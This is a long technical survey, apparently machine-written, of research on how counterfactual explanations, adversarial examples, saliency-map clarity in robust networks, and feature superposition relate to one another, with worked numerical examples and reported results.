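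| Counterfactual method | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Wachter's search resembles the two gradient-based attacks more than it resembles NAE, the method most similar to C-CHVAE. The answer therefore depends more on whether a method is limited to realistic inputs than on whether its designers wanted to explain or to attack.

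However, the set-up favoured agreement between the counterfactual methods and the attacks. C-CHVAE and NAE shared a generative model, every method used Euclidean distance, and the counterfactual methods could change any feature, including a person's age or race. Wachter and colleagues had recommended a different distance to avoid the kind of result that attacks produce. The experiments show that a search finds the same thing whether it is called an explanation or an attack, but they don't show that an explanation designed for a customer would look like an attack.

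### Training on unfinished counterfactuals

If the two searches are so similar, a developer might be able to use one search to improve both a model's explanations and its robustness. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do this by searching for counterfactuals while the model is still learning. They start each search from a training example, pick a different class at random and move the input towards that class in small steps.

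The counterfactual is finished once the model assigns a high enough probability to the new class. Training compares it with real examples of that class and adjusts the model to reduce the gap between them. The method also saves an unfinished counterfactual from earlier on this path, the most altered one in which every feature has still changed by less than ε. It treats this version as an adversarial example and trains the model to keep giving it the original label.

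Altmeyer and colleagues note that this departs from Freiesleben's definition. They identify adversarial examples by the size of the change and don't require the model to misclassify them. An unfinished counterfactual may still receive the correct prediction. Their definition is reasonable for training, where the aim is to keep the prediction stable under small changes, but it assumes that a small change never alters the correct answer.

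They tested the method on nine datasets against conventionally trained networks. Their main measure of implausibility is the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the class it is meant to reach. This distance fell by 16% on average and by 59% on one synthetic dataset. It fell by about 10% on two credit-risk datasets and hardly changed on the census data. A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the real data, fell by 50% and 25% on the two credit-risk datasets.

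These figures cover only the searches that succeeded. On one credit dataset, 72% of searches reached the desired prediction, compared with 100% for the conventional network. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the training removes implausible solutions that require only small changes, and that longer searches would succeed more often. But without longer searches, more than a quarter of the people in that dataset would get no explanation.

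Under gradient attacks, the accuracy of the conventional networks fell almost to zero in some cases, while the networks with counterfactual training remained much more accurate. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional network is a weak baseline. A more informative comparison is with a version that kept only the adversarial part of the method, which amounts to a form of adversarial training. This version was also more robust than the conventional networks and often gave more plausible counterfactuals, although the full method was the most consistent. Training a model to resist small changes therefore also improved the explanations that a search could find, which supports the idea of a shared mechanism.

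The method can also make a model less sensitive to features that people can't change. When Altmeyer and colleagues protected age in this way, the total change a person needed to make in the other features fell by 66% on one credit dataset but rose by 18% on the other.

### What the applicant can do with the explanation

A counterfactual can accurately describe the model and still be bad advice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) finds that following one may "game the predictor" without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict. In hiring, for example, qualified applicants may be more likely to use certain keywords in their CVs, but adding those keywords doesn't make an applicant better at the job.

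Our applicant could adopt two pets. Her form would then be truthful and the model would approve her, but she would be no more able to repay the loan. The bank would probably lose money, and she might end up with a debt she can't afford. The paper therefore proposes recommending only changes that improve the real outcome, and designing the model so that people who improve get accepted. This requires some knowledge of cause and effect. Wachter and colleagues had avoided causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public.

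Even good advice may no longer work by the time an applicant has followed it. Freiesleben points out that someone who spends five years working towards a higher salary will also be five years older, and the bank may reject her because of her age or may have switched to a different model.

The value of the explanation therefore depends on what she wants it for. If she wants to contest the decision, an explanation that mentions pets is more useful than one that mentions salary, because it shows that the model relies on something irrelevant. It would also show other applicants what to lie about. The bank could avoid this by preventing the search from changing the number of pets. Customers would then receive only sensible-looking advice about salaries and loans, but the model would still favor people with pets.

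## Image classifiers: why robust models have clearer saliency maps

Training a loan model to resist small changes also gave it more plausible counterfactuals. Image researchers had noticed a similar side effect some years earlier. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew saliency maps for networks that classify handwritten digits and images from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. The maps of ordinary networks looked like noise. In the maps of adversarially trained networks, a person could make out the object's edges, even though the team had processed the values only by scaling and clipping them for display. They judged the maps by eye and described the experiments as "only exploratory".

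They also attacked the networks with much larger changes to the image than in training. For ordinary networks, the altered image looked like a noisy copy of the original. For adversarially trained networks, it often looked like a member of another class, so the attack had to change features that a person would also notice.

A simplified task from the same paper suggests why. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak ones, which are random numbers shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.03, a classifier that averages them is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can reverse the shift by moving each weak feature 0.06 away from the label, which cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature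 and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. The averaging classifier's saliency map would be an even grey across the 10,000 weak features. The adversarially trained classifier's map would be easier to read, with a single bright point, because the model doesn't use most of the evidence.

### Robustness and alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the judgement by eye with two quantities:

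- The robustness ρ(x) of an image x is the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction, which is the distance to the decision boundary.
- The alignment α(x) is |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖. Here g is the saliency map, meaning the gradient of the predicted class's score. To get ⟨x, g⟩, multiply each pixel by its gradient and add up the results. ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g.

Alignment measures how closely the saliency map resembles the image. For an image of a given norm, alignment is highest when the map is a scaled copy of the image.

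In a linear classifier with two classes, the two quantities are equal. The classifier computes a score ⟨x, z⟩ from the input x and its weights z, and the sign of the score determines the class. A change of length e in the input moves the score by at most e · ‖z‖, when the change is parallel to z. The smallest change that brings the score to zero therefore has length |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖. The gradient of the score is z, so the alignment is also |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖. For the earlier model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (1, 1, 1), both quantities equal 1.5/√5.25, or about 0.65.

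Robustness and alignment are no longer equal when the score includes a constant. If the model adds 1 to every score, this input scores 2.5 and its robustness rises to 1.09. The gradient doesn't change, so the alignment stays at 0.65. The difference of 0.44 is the constant divided by ‖z‖.

Neural networks contain many such constants, called biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every score, and it follows that each score equals ⟨x, gradient⟩ even though the network isn't linear. With biases, the score is ⟨x, gradient⟩ plus a remainder. A network with several classes adds another complication, because an attacker only has to overturn the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival. Etmann and colleagues combine these points in a bound:

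ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖ḡ† − ḡ‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

- ρ̃(x) is an estimate of the robustness that treats the network as linear near x.
- g† is the gradient of the lead over the nearest rival, while g is the gradient of the predicted class's score alone. The bars mean that both are scaled to length 1, so the middle term grows with the angle between them.
- β† is the part of the lead that comes from the biases.

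When the last two terms are small, a robust image must have a saliency map that resembles it, but when they are large, the map may look nothing like the image.

### Averages and single images

Etmann and colleagues produced networks of varying robustness by penalising large gradients of the training loss instead of using adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned ResNet50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths. They then used three kinds of attack to create 1,000 adversarial examples per network.

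Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off for the most robust digit networks. Within a single digit network, the images with the most aligned maps were also the hardest to attack, but there was no visible correlation within an ImageNet network. A clear map of one photograph is therefore no evidence that the prediction for it is hard to attack, even if networks with clearer maps are more robust on average.

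The bias term helps explain the difference. In the least robust ImageNet network, the median size of the linear part was about 40% of the median lead. In the most robust network it was almost 100%, so the penalty had made the network behave more like the linear model. On the digits, the linear part accounted for nearly all of the lead until median robustness reached about 2.4, then fell below half of it at around the point where alignment levelled off.

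Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how readable a map is. The black background of a digit has pixel value zero, so it adds nothing to ⟨x, g⟩, even where a missing stroke distinguishes one digit from another. Changing the colour space or normalisation of the images changes the alignment. A map that reproduced the photograph would get the highest possible alignment without showing which part mattered.

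### Patterns that people cannot see

The noise in an ordinary network's map may accurately reflect what the network uses, rather than being a fault in the explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a reason to think so in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget. The weak features in the simplified task are useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs also contain many such features, which people can't see but ordinary networks learn to use.

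They tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

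The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, even though the labels in its training set look random to a person. Chance accuracy is 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

In a harder version, the new label depended on the original class, so every image that looked like a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would misclassify the test photographs, but the new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

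If a network gets some of its accuracy from these patterns, a faithful saliency map has to include them, and it will look like noise. A method that forces the map to look clean hides them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people, so getting both requires changing how the model is trained. A defender may still learn from the noisy map that the model depends on things an attacker can change without anyone noticing, but not what those things are.

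Some of the noise may have a different source. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got similar results, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. But they found that some attacks, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit quirks of one particular network. To identify these, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points, because an attack that alters a real pattern in the data should affect the copies too.

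When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the copies. At the usual limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues then trained new networks on attacks designed not to affect the copies. These networks reached 11.3% accuracy in the random version and 7.8% in the harder one, about the same as guessing. So non-robust features seem to account for nearly all of these attacks at the usual limit, but a saliency map may also reflect accidents of a single training run.

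Philosophers also disagree about whether the invisible patterns are features of the world at all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether people miss them because of limited eyesight or because they have trouble grasping patterns spread across a whole image. It also cites experiments on two kinds of adversarial image in which people agreed with the machine's label more often than chance, so at least some of these patterns may be partly visible. For an auditor, this dispute matters less than whether the patterns will still be present in the images the classifier is used on.

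### How adversarial training changes the map

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, but this alone doesn't explain why the map becomes sparse, with a few bright pixels on a dark background. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sparsity to how the budget limits the attack. In the earlier linear model, the harm from moving every feature by ε was proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so training against this attack works like a penalty on that sum. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42, so the penalty favours the first, which uses only one feature.

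Lunk and colleagues extend this argument to two-layer ReLU networks. They analyse a training objective closely related to adversarial training, and identical to it for some loss functions, as the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the budget shrinks towards zero. They prove that, in the limit, training selects a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate classifiers, a simple one whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values on average. With the budgets used in practice, networks usually also lose some accuracy, so the theorem covers only part of what adversarial training does.

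A sparse map could still highlight the wrong pixels. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation of why the bright pixels tend to fall on the object. Most possible changes to a photograph, such as adding static, make it less realistic. If a network responds less to these changes than to realistic ones, its gradient must point mostly in realistic directions. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this weaker response and a gradient that points mostly in realistic directions are equivalent for very small amounts of noise.

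They also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier is nonzero only in the parts of the image that carry information about the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, for example, the ideal gradient is zero everywhere except on the animal. They hypothesize that robust networks resemble this ideal, and support this with experiments on adversarial training and two other ways of making networks robust. They compared each network's gradients with those of an image-generating model, and found a closer match in networks that were robust to unrealistic changes to the image. They also identify a regime of "excessive robustness", so making a network more robust doesn't always improve its saliency map.

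Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be a deeper cause of both the vulnerability to adversarial examples and the noise in saliency maps, but neither paper examines how networks store features.

If robust networks have clear saliency maps, a developer might try to make a network robust by training it to have clear maps. Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, trained a network to match the saliency maps of a second, already trained network, and then to concentrate its sensitivity on the most important pixels of the object. On CIFAR-10, it classified 54.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, compared with 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training. The paper also tested JARN, an earlier method that trains the gradient to resemble the image. JARN's accuracy was 67.20% against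 the fast gradient sign method but only 0.26% against AutoAttack, so a gradient that resembles the image is clearly not enough to make a network robust.

### Whether a clearer map is a better explanation

In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues still treated the idea that robust networks are easier to understand as an unconfirmed hypothesis. How clear a saliency map looks is a poor test of that hypothesis because, as Srinivas and colleagues note, judging maps by appearance has encouraged methods that produce striking maps unrelated to the model's behaviour.

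Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, instead used several measures to compare ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They used three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes). Each cell below gives the results for plain gradient maps under the three kinds of training, in that order.

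| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Change in the map relative to change in the output (lower is steadier) | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset, though only slightly on ImageNette. The maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image. However, they became less stable relative to changes in the network's output. This may be partly because the measure divides by the change in output, which adversarial training reduces. Blurring recovered most of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10. These tests used random noise,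 so they don't show how much someone could change the maps deliberately.

The team measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that the map ranked highest and checking how far the network's accuracy fell. A bigger fall gives a higher score. Adversarial training made little difference for plain gradients. Their score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette, where blurring then raised it to 0.19. Adversarial training helped more with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST.

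Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, and to 3.14 with blurring. But the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, so for everyday use the clearer maps increased trust in the less accurate networks. More trust may be justified where attacks are likely, because these networks resist attacks far better.

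Another approach is to specify during training what the network's saliency map should look like. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) modified adversarial training to also require that the Grad-CAM heatmap stay the same under attack and match a guide map. They tested this on VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, and on Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife-camera pictures from four locations.

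The networks became much more robust. On LabelMe, one of the four photograph collections, accuracy under attack was 55.66%, compared with 4.24% after ordinary training and 7.31% for the best competing method. But accuracy was the same without the guide map, so the guide contributed nothing to robustness there.

Chen and colleagues tested the heatmaps in two ways. Removing the highlighted region should greatly lower the network's confidence, while keeping only that region should barely change it. The full method did better than the version without a guide map on both tests for one of the eight datasets, worse on both for three, and had mixed results for the other four. On LabelMe, for example, removing the highlighted region lowered confidence by 26.28 points without the guide map and by 19.71 with it.

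The choice of guide may be part of the problem. To avoid paying people to mark the important regions, Chen and colleagues used a greyscale copy of the image, which treats bright pixels as important. For a black dog on snow, this guide would mark the snow as more important than the dog. When they used regions marked by people instead, a network trained on a different image collection improved its accuracy on SUN09 from 39.04% to 45.44%.

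## Superposition: one internal cause of attacks and of unclear explanations

The explanations so far of why robust networks have clearer saliency maps concern what a network responds to, not how it stores what it has learned. One hypothesis is that networks store more features than they can keep separate. The overlap between features would make a network's internal parts hard to interpret and also give attackers something to exploit.

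### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space. A "feature" here is a property such as a dog's snout or a reference to royalty, rather than a single pixel or an entry on a form. The best-known evidence for this comes from the points that networks assign to words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads roughly to "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

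Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, so some of the features' directions must overlap. As a result, when the network reads off how strongly one feature is present, it also picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When most features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

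The pentagon works because its errors are rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a false signal of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two features. The ReLUs at the network's output remove the negative values, and subtracting a constant of about 0.31 removes the false signals on the neighbours. This fails when both neighbours of a feature are present, because their false signals on that feature add up to 0.62. But if each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, both neighbours are present in only 1% of inputs. In larger spaces the overlaps can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

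Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. Suppose the first neuron's axis lines up with the first direction of the pentagon. The neuron then responds at strength 1 to the first feature and at 0.31 to each of the two neighbouring features, so a person who collects the inputs that activate it will find three unrelated properties. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles to each other produce them if the features' directions run diagonally between the neurons' axes.

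Researchers often try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they are estimates, and nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check them against.

### How overlap helps an attacker

Suppose 100 features share 50 dimensions, with their directions spread out evenly. Any two of them overlap by about 0.1. If we ignore the ReLUs, the gradient of the output for the first feature has one entry of 1 and 99 entries of about 0.1, some positive and some negative. A saliency map of this gradient shows one bright point surrounded by faint noise that has no obvious connection with the feature. The noise is accurate, because each of the other features does affect the output.

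An attacker who can change every feature by ε can move this output by about 11ε, compared with ε without overlap. The linear model with 10,000 small weights had the same weakness, and superposition would explain where such weights come from. The weakness rarely shows on ordinary inputs, because they contain few features and the effects partly cancel.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on their small networks with attacks whose Euclidean length was a tenth of the average input's. They calculated the best attack on each feature directly, because the ReLUs were at zero so often that gradients were little help in finding attacks. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data might not reduce this vulnerability, since superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.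 But the team was hesitant to say how much superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice, because there are good theories that don't involve it.

### Four classes in a plane

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out which attack superposition should produce. They used an artificial task in which each input lists the amount of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress this list into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Researchers can recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they know for certain whether the network is wrong.

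In their trained networks, the evidence for a class moves the activations in that class's direction, and the network reads the class's score along the same direction. Take four classes whose directions lie in a plane at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees:

- Class 1 is (1, 0).
- Class 2 is (0, 1).
- Class 3 is (−1, 0).
- Class 4 is (0, −1).

An attacker wants to raise the score for class 2 relative to class 1. Subtracting the direction of class 1 from that of class 2 gives (−1, 1). Stevinson and colleagues prove that, when the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the best attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and (−1, 1). The overlaps for classes 1 to 4 are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the attack changes the evidence for classes 3 and 4 as much as the evidence for classes 1 and 2.

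| Arrangement of the four directions | Best change of length 1 | Resulting shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| In a plane, 90 degrees apart | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| All at right angles, in four dimensions | (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 1.41 |

For example, suppose the evidence is (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), so the correct answer is class 1. In the plane, evidence for class 3 counts against class 1, and evidence for class 4 counts against class 2. The scores for classes 1 and 2 are therefore 0.8 and 0.5, and the network answers correctly. An attack of length 0.16 changes the evidence to (0.82, 0.68, 0.18, 0.02). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score is now 0.64 and the score for class 2 is 0.66, so the network incorrectly answers class 2.

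When this network's four directions are at right angles, each score equals the evidence for its class. Any change that flips the prediction then also changes the correct answer, so the network has no adversarial examples.

The gradient of the margin in the plane is (−1, 1, 1, −1). A saliency map explaining why the network scored class 1 above class 2 would therefore give the evidence for classes 3 and 4 as much weight as the evidence for classes 1 and 2. The map would puzzle anyone who knew the task, even though it describes the network correctly. The confusing entries, those for classes 3 and 4, also give an attacker extra ways to change the margin.

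The number of features per dimension doesn't determine which attack works best, because the features' directions also matter. Stevinson and colleagues compare two ways of adding a third class to a plane that already contains classes 1 and 2. If the third class's direction is at 45 degrees, halfway between the other two, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for the third class. If it is at −45 degrees, the same attack changes the evidence for the third class more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

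### Experiments on small networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on this task with 6, 30 and 90 classes, giving each network a third as many dimensions as classes. They ran a standard gradient attack and compared it with the predicted attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92 for the three sizes, while random changes scored 0.

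This close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the networks are linear and a gradient attack should find something near the best direction with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Attacks that used only the network's outputs also tended towards the predicted direction, but less closely. For the largest networks, two such methods scored 0.79 and 0.55.

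In one control experiment, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned a direction for each class at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In another, the team forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes left the evidence for that class unchanged.

They also varied the number of classes and dimensions separately. Under attack, the network got 11.1% of inputs right with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% right with ten classes in five dimensions, so the crowding matters more than the number of classes.

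Superposition might also explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks, because rotating everything leaves the overlaps between directions unchanged. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how the evidence for different classes was correlated in the training data. With no correlation, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. In language models, *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that patterns of interference shared by two small models also predicted how larger models could be influenced.

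In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They tested the connection in both directions, using networks that represent 100 features with 20 units.

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on data that ranged from having every feature present in every input to having each feature present 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Changing sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend they found, because sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero and so should be harder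 to attack.

Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training to change robustness. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined closely, the robust network's average overlap was about half the ordinary network's. Many of the robust networks were harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, which fits the example with the third class.

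These results suggest a different view of non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues treated as patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that separate the classes. In the relabelling experiment, networks learned to recognise real animals from attacked images with wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this was possible because the attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful for classification.

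### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Real image classifiers are not linear, and nobody knows all their features. Stevinson and colleagues avoided having to know all the features by studying only the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and passed the activations through a narrow layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had two to ten dimensions.

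For each successful attack, they measured how much the altered pixels raised or lowered the score of every class, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the target, since any successful attack has to affect those. In one attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car, the altered pixels also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

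| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects of an attack well when the layer is narrow. This is partly a consequence of the set-up, because an attack in two dimensions has few ways to move from one class towards another, so its effects on the remaining classes can't vary much. But the pattern also appeared without a narrow layer when the team used stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The activations then varied along fewer directions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

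The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten greatly reduced the overlap between class directions, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Because ordinary accuracy rose, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. By contrast, giving each class its own dimension in the artificial task had stopped every attack.

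Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue against another explanation, that narrow layers make networks fragile in general. As the layer widened, accuracy on images with blur, noise or bad weather rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in line with accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy under attack stayed low. This is a reasonable argument that vulnerability to attacks differs from general fragility, but it doesn't show that overlap in the last layer makes the attacks possible. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the attacks may exploit something else.

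The authors conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so superposition may be the main weakness in networks with too little capacity to represent features separately and matter less in others.

Their account of transfer, which relies on a shared arrangement of classes in the last layer, couldn't explain why attacks transfer between networks that were first trained on other data. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 had similar overlaps between classes from one training run to the next. But when the team started from a network already trained on millions of other images, the ten class directions were about equally spaced and their order differed between runs.

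### Whether robust networks have less superposition

If superposition is a major cause of attacks, adversarial training should reduce it in real networks as well as in toy ones. Gorton and Lewis tested this on moderate-sized image classifiers (ResNet18s) trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. They trained SAEs on the classifiers' activations and found that, with the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

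Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because overlapping features are harder for an SAE to separate. But activations that vary along only a few directions would also be easy to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. They tested only whether robustness affects this indirect measure of superposition here. They could not test whether changing superposition would make a real network more robust, because there is no known way to change superposition alone.

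They also counted how many SAE features were active. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A weaker attack raised it only to 128.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. Elimadi uses the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 units, and multiplies the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weak features stand in for non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

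This result shows that the explanation can work, but the experiment's design makes the result almost inevitable. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input's length, which is about 1 or more, while the weak features never exceed 0.2. A network gains little by storing values when an attack can be five times as large. Ilyas and colleagues also defined non-robust features differently, by whether their link to the correct label survives an attack, and Elimadi's network has no labels because it only reconstructs its input.

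In other experiments, adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures the effective number of features in a layer by training an SAE and calculating each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of these shares. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. The measure of superposition is the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks, where the true value is known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94.

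Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on a network's features depends on the network's capacity relative to its task. Training as much as doubled the effective number of features when the task was to tell two classes apart, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Very small networks lost features on every task, while large ones gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers. A network can therefore become more robust while its measured superposition increases.

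Both sets of results could be right. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis have five times as many features as units, and their ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so both probably had too little capacity to represent every feature separately. Bereska and colleagues also saw features disappear under those conditions. But the two teams measured different things, and neither measured overlap directly in a real network. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

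### Simpler features and smaller circuits

Adversarial training may not make a network's computation easier to follow, even if it leaves the network with fewer features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, by comparing two copies trained further on the same billion tokens of text. One copy had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training in which the attacks altered the model's internal representations of words rather than the words themselves. On text not used in training, such an attack raised the prediction loss by 1.64 for the ordinary copy and by 0.36 for the adversarially trained one.

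The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Both models got more than 99% of these right, so a difference in ability can't explain differences in how they work. An SAE reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error. The robust model also used 26% fewer SAE features on the task (1,196 instead of 1,612).

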